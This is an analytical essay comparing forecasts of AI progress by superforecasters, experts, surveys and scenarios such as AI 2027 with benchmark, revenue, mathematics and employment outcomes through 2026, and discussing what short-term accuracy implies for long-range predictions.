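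Sometimes measurements are too imprecise to test a forecast's range. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 had a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours, as she recalled in Planned Obsolescence (2026). METR's spring measurement of Claude Mythos Preview had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, wider than Cotra's range. By February, Cotra already thought her range was too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

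A scenario such as *AI 2027* needs another method because it describes a sequence of events without giving a probability for each. Its creators estimate a "pace of progress", which is 100% if events happen on the scenario's schedule. For example, the scenario begins in April 2025 and has AI companies worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October. Two months in the scenario therefore took six months in reality, a pace of about 33% for that prediction.

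These methods work for benchmark scores, revenue and milestones with dates, but not yet for most long-range forecasts. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes when the institute reviewed them, and most of the questions about AGI won't be answered for years.

### Where forecasters were too slow

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest to forecast results on four benchmarks for June 2022. The median forecast for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 12.7%, and the best model scored 50.3%. For MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. The result on a test of recognising actions in video was slightly above the forecast. Progress was slower than forecast only on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether models can classify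 images altered to fool them. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of a Metaculus tournament, which also offered prize money, found that forecasters had again underestimated progress on benchmarks.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey with what had happened by early 2023, and judged the researchers' timing "just right" overall. The 2022 survey did worse. Researchers had expected to wait years for AI that could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months of the survey.

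The persuasion tournament took place in the same year. These are the probabilities its participants gave to results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

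Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that even the experts had not expected the gold medal until 2030. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so a general reluctance to believe in new technology doesn't explain these errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of the amount superforecasters expected and a sixtieth of the amount experts expected.

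The largest error came later, from people inside the field. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, twelve years after the date the same survey gave for machines outperforming people at *every* task. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that nine mathematicians checked the argument and that one of them, Timothy Gowers, would have recommended it to the field's leading journal without hesitation. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, with a version that a computer can check. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has called the problem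 "apparently settled", though the institute's formal process continues.

The wait was 21 months, compared with the about 29 years implied by the median forecast of 2054. If the chance of success is the same every year, that median implies only about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd, who follows AI closely and expected fast progress, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

Some people predicted events too early but were much closer to the truth. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 60% forecast by Aidan McLau that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36, where zero is perfect. A researcher who expected 2054 would have given roughly 2% for 2025 and scored almost zero. Yet McLau was off by nine months and the researcher by 28 years. Scoring a single deadline can reward the less accurate forecaster, so a good test uses several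 dates.

Todd says he was wrong because he expected a bigger gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that nobody has solved. Research is harder than exams, as forecasters expected, but they overestimated how many years that would add. By September AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems with known answers. Epoch AI also keeps a list of 49 open problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn AI had solved five of them alone and people working with AI had solved another five. Those ten are only 20% of the list, but they include one of the three problems whose solution would count as a breakthrough.

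### The panel that events overtook

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began only in 2025, after most of the surprises in Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament. Its members could take those surprises into account, and several of their forecasts still fell behind quickly. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and compared its forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
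| FrontierMath | Mostly below Todd's 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Averages well below Todd's 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
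| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had also forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030, and AI came within three points of that more than three years early. He attributes the underestimate to two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends, but the new one continued. He also misread small increases. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so on a steady exponential trend 10% would become 20% over the same length of time, but he had been inclined to expect 12%.

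The panel's forecasts from the spring of 2026 also imply that progress was about to slow. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by December, a doubling about every seven months, which is close to the long-run trend. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the same group's median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so each doubling after December would have to take at least 29 months. Some panelists may have doubted that METR could still measure such long tasks, which would be a sensible reason for a late date. Otherwise, the experts were predicting that a seven-year trend would slow about fourfold at the end of the year.

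Superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, and their median date for AGI was also slightly earlier. In 2022 they had been much more doubtful than the experts, so people who quote the tournament to show what superforecasters think about AI are quoting an outdated view.

### Forecasts that were close or too fast

One group of forecasters did well on benchmarks for 2025. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

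| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores while the survey was open, including FrontierMath to 24%.)

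The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, while LEAP's more distinguished panel, answering months later, expected a lower score even by the end of the following year. Their forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The starting figure in the survey was out of date, but even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

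*AI 2027* went further and described month by month how AI would speed up its own development. Its creators have graded it twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they put the figure at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

The story predicted a score of 85% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It also overestimated how fast company valuations would rise and how much AI would speed up AI research. The August update rates the forecast of public attention to AI as the least accurate, because the results of the survey meant to track it had hardly changed. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but nothing like that seems to have happened.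 The section on the automation of coding in early 2026 has been much more accurate. So has the prediction that China's best models would be about six months behind; one index put the gap at four months.

Revenue grew faster than the story predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The story's figure for September 2026 was $38 billion, but by Todd's account, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

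The grading has weaknesses. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, although they published the full list. The August figure also excludes the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had scored poorly, so some of the rise from 65% may come from the shorter list. The result for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. They were growing at 104% of the pace that the original model implied, but at 66% of the pace shown on a graph that the project had published with an error.

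The story runs for 33 months, from April 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. At 90% of the story's pace, the same events would take 37 months and end in the spring of 2028. At 70%, they would take 47 months and end in early 2029. These dates assume a constant pace, but it may well speed up or slow down. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the last stage, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, until between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

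A pace below 100% doesn't mean the forecasters were too optimistic by the same amount. Lifland said on a podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the story's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published it, their medians were later. Someone who expected the same ending at the end of 2028 was in effect predicting a pace of 33/45, or 73%. On that reading, the story's timeline was a little too fast, but the beliefs behind it have been about right so far. The story's final year, in which AI takes over the research, is the hardest part to predict and hasn't been tested yet.

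In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions: three are on track, one is wrong, two are open and two are too recent to judge. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fade away.

### Todd's ranking and his choice of questions

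Todd concludes that nearly everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He says superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI researchers did somewhat better, and he did better than most. He thinks company leaders were too optimistic, but "only a little". His rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months arrives in six to eighteen months.

Portfolio reports that LEAP's public sample expected less progress than its experts on 71% of questions, which independently supports the ranking of the public. The verdict on company leaders depends much more on which statements count. The three predictions by company leaders that AI Forecast Ledger has settled were all misses, but the site picks out bold claims, whereas Todd judges the leaders mainly on what the technology can do. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months fits the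 rule fairly well, since the share at his own company was 80% after fourteen months, but predictions about jobs fit it badly.

The timing of Todd's comparison also biases it toward finding forecasts too slow. A forecast that AI will score 32% by the end of 2026 is proved too low as soon as a model scores 33%, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. Anyone who reviews end-of-year forecasts in October will therefore find most of those that were too slow and hardly any that were too fast. Four of the five rows in the LEAP table have this bias. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, which he thinks may prove too high, was still undecided when he wrote.

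The bias can't explain the FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro results, which passed the forecasts a year early and by wide margins. It also doesn't affect forecasts for the end of 2025, because their deadline has passed. In the AI Digest survey, results beat the median forecast on four of five benchmarks, though two of those differences were tiny. *AI 2027*'s benchmark and valuation forecasts for 2025 were too high. So the claim that almost everybody underestimated the pace of progress holds for superforecasters, most academics and the general public. People who already expected AGI within a few years underestimated it only in their forecasts about money.

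Finally, Todd's technical questions are nearly all about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. He asks nothing about robots, medicine or running a business. A list with as many questions about household robots as about mathematics might have produced a different headline result.

### Benchmarks and the economy

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Some company leaders had expected more, with Amodei warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and Sam Altman saying that whole categories of job might vanish. By mid-2026 both had softened these predictions. Altman said he had expected AI to remove more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according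 to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no major shifts in the jobs most exposed to AI.

*A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (Wolfe, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that his industry was "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". The concession came at a convenient time, as OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The economist David Autor suggested that AI leaders may have noticed how slowly the job market was changing, or realised that it is bad business to say your product will destroy the economy. Whatever the motive, the evidence on jobs supports Altman's assessment.

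Almost everyone predicted that AI would have no visible effect on growth yet, including people who expect AGI within a few years, so the absence of one is weaker evidence than it seems. The effects that economists forecast would also be hard to see. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that, in a survey of economists, AI experts and superforecasters by Karger and colleagues, moderate AI progress adds only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Statisticians often revise a year's growth figure by more than that.

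The revenue results are compatible with the GDP results. A hundred billion dollars a year is a very large sum for two companies that earned about $6 billion between them at the end of 2024, but it is only about 0.3% of American GDP, and many of the customers are abroad. Forecasters could therefore be badly wrong about revenue and still be right about the economy. But if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach about 9% of GDP in three years. Economists would easily detect that, and sceptics could no longer take reassurance from a small effect on GDP.

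Revenue is the best evidence against the view that benchmark scores mean nothing, since businesses don't usually spend that much on a product that fails to help them. But it doesn't show that AI can do whole jobs. The International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, warns of an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful a system will be, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Naam calculates the size of the gap for *AI 2027* from OpenAI's and Google's records of their own researchers' work. He finds that the story overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real tasks that AI completes reliably.

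The hundredfold difference in task length and the pace of 70 to 90% measure different things. A hundredfold difference is 6.6 doublings, or about two and a half years at the rate since 2023. The scenario also used the time a newcomer needs for tidy benchmark tasks, while Naam used the time a company's own staff need for their daily work. The scenario has done fairly well on the measures it named, but anyone who read them as a forecast of what AI would be doing in offices by late 2026 was much too optimistic.

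### What a short-term record says about 2046

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament give some reason to trust the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. The experts gave the Olympiad medal 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, so someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI would now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because the results are not independent. The rapid improvement of language models caused all four, so their combined weight is probably closer to that of one result than to that of four.

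Across all 38 settled questions, which include climate, nuclear weapons and biology, the experts' advantage disappears. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that every correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the long-run risk of catastrophe was close to zero. That test did not cover predicted dates for AGI. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

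The reason may be that people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late often agree about the next benchmark result but disagree about what it means. If one person expects AGI in 2030, another expects it in 2060, and both predicted 40% on FrontierMath, then a result of 40.7% gives no reason to prefer either date. The second person may think that success at mathematics is weak evidence of success at most jobs. Short-term results count against a late date only if that date assumed slow short-term progress. Many of the 2022 superforecasters seem to have assumed this, and researchers who put AI's first great mathematical proof in the 2050s certainly did. They have good reason to move their dates for mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but less reason to move their dates for work such as plumbing.

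In the institute's review, individual experts also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours both programs. In AI, extending the trend would have done far better than assuming no change, and Todd's worst forecasts were those that departed from the latest trend.

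Success in forecasting a trend over a year or two doesn't imply success over twenty. The time horizon has doubled every 196.5 days on the trend since 2019, and every 130.8 days on the trend since 2023. After one year, the faster rate gives a horizon 1.9 times as long as the slower rate does, a difference that METR's measurements can barely detect. After five years it is about 25 times as long, and after twenty the ratio is in the hundreds of thousands. The date at which the horizon reaches a fixed target depends less on the rate, since the slower rate takes 1.5 times as long to get there. This assumes that both trends continue, and a forecaster's success in 2026 is not evidence that they will.

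Superforecasters' skill has the same limit. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The end of 2046 is about 24 times as far away as 300 days.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%. If he does say so, the superforecasters will have made another bad error about AI. Otherwise, the two groups will earn near-perfect Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.008, even if AGI arrives in 2031.
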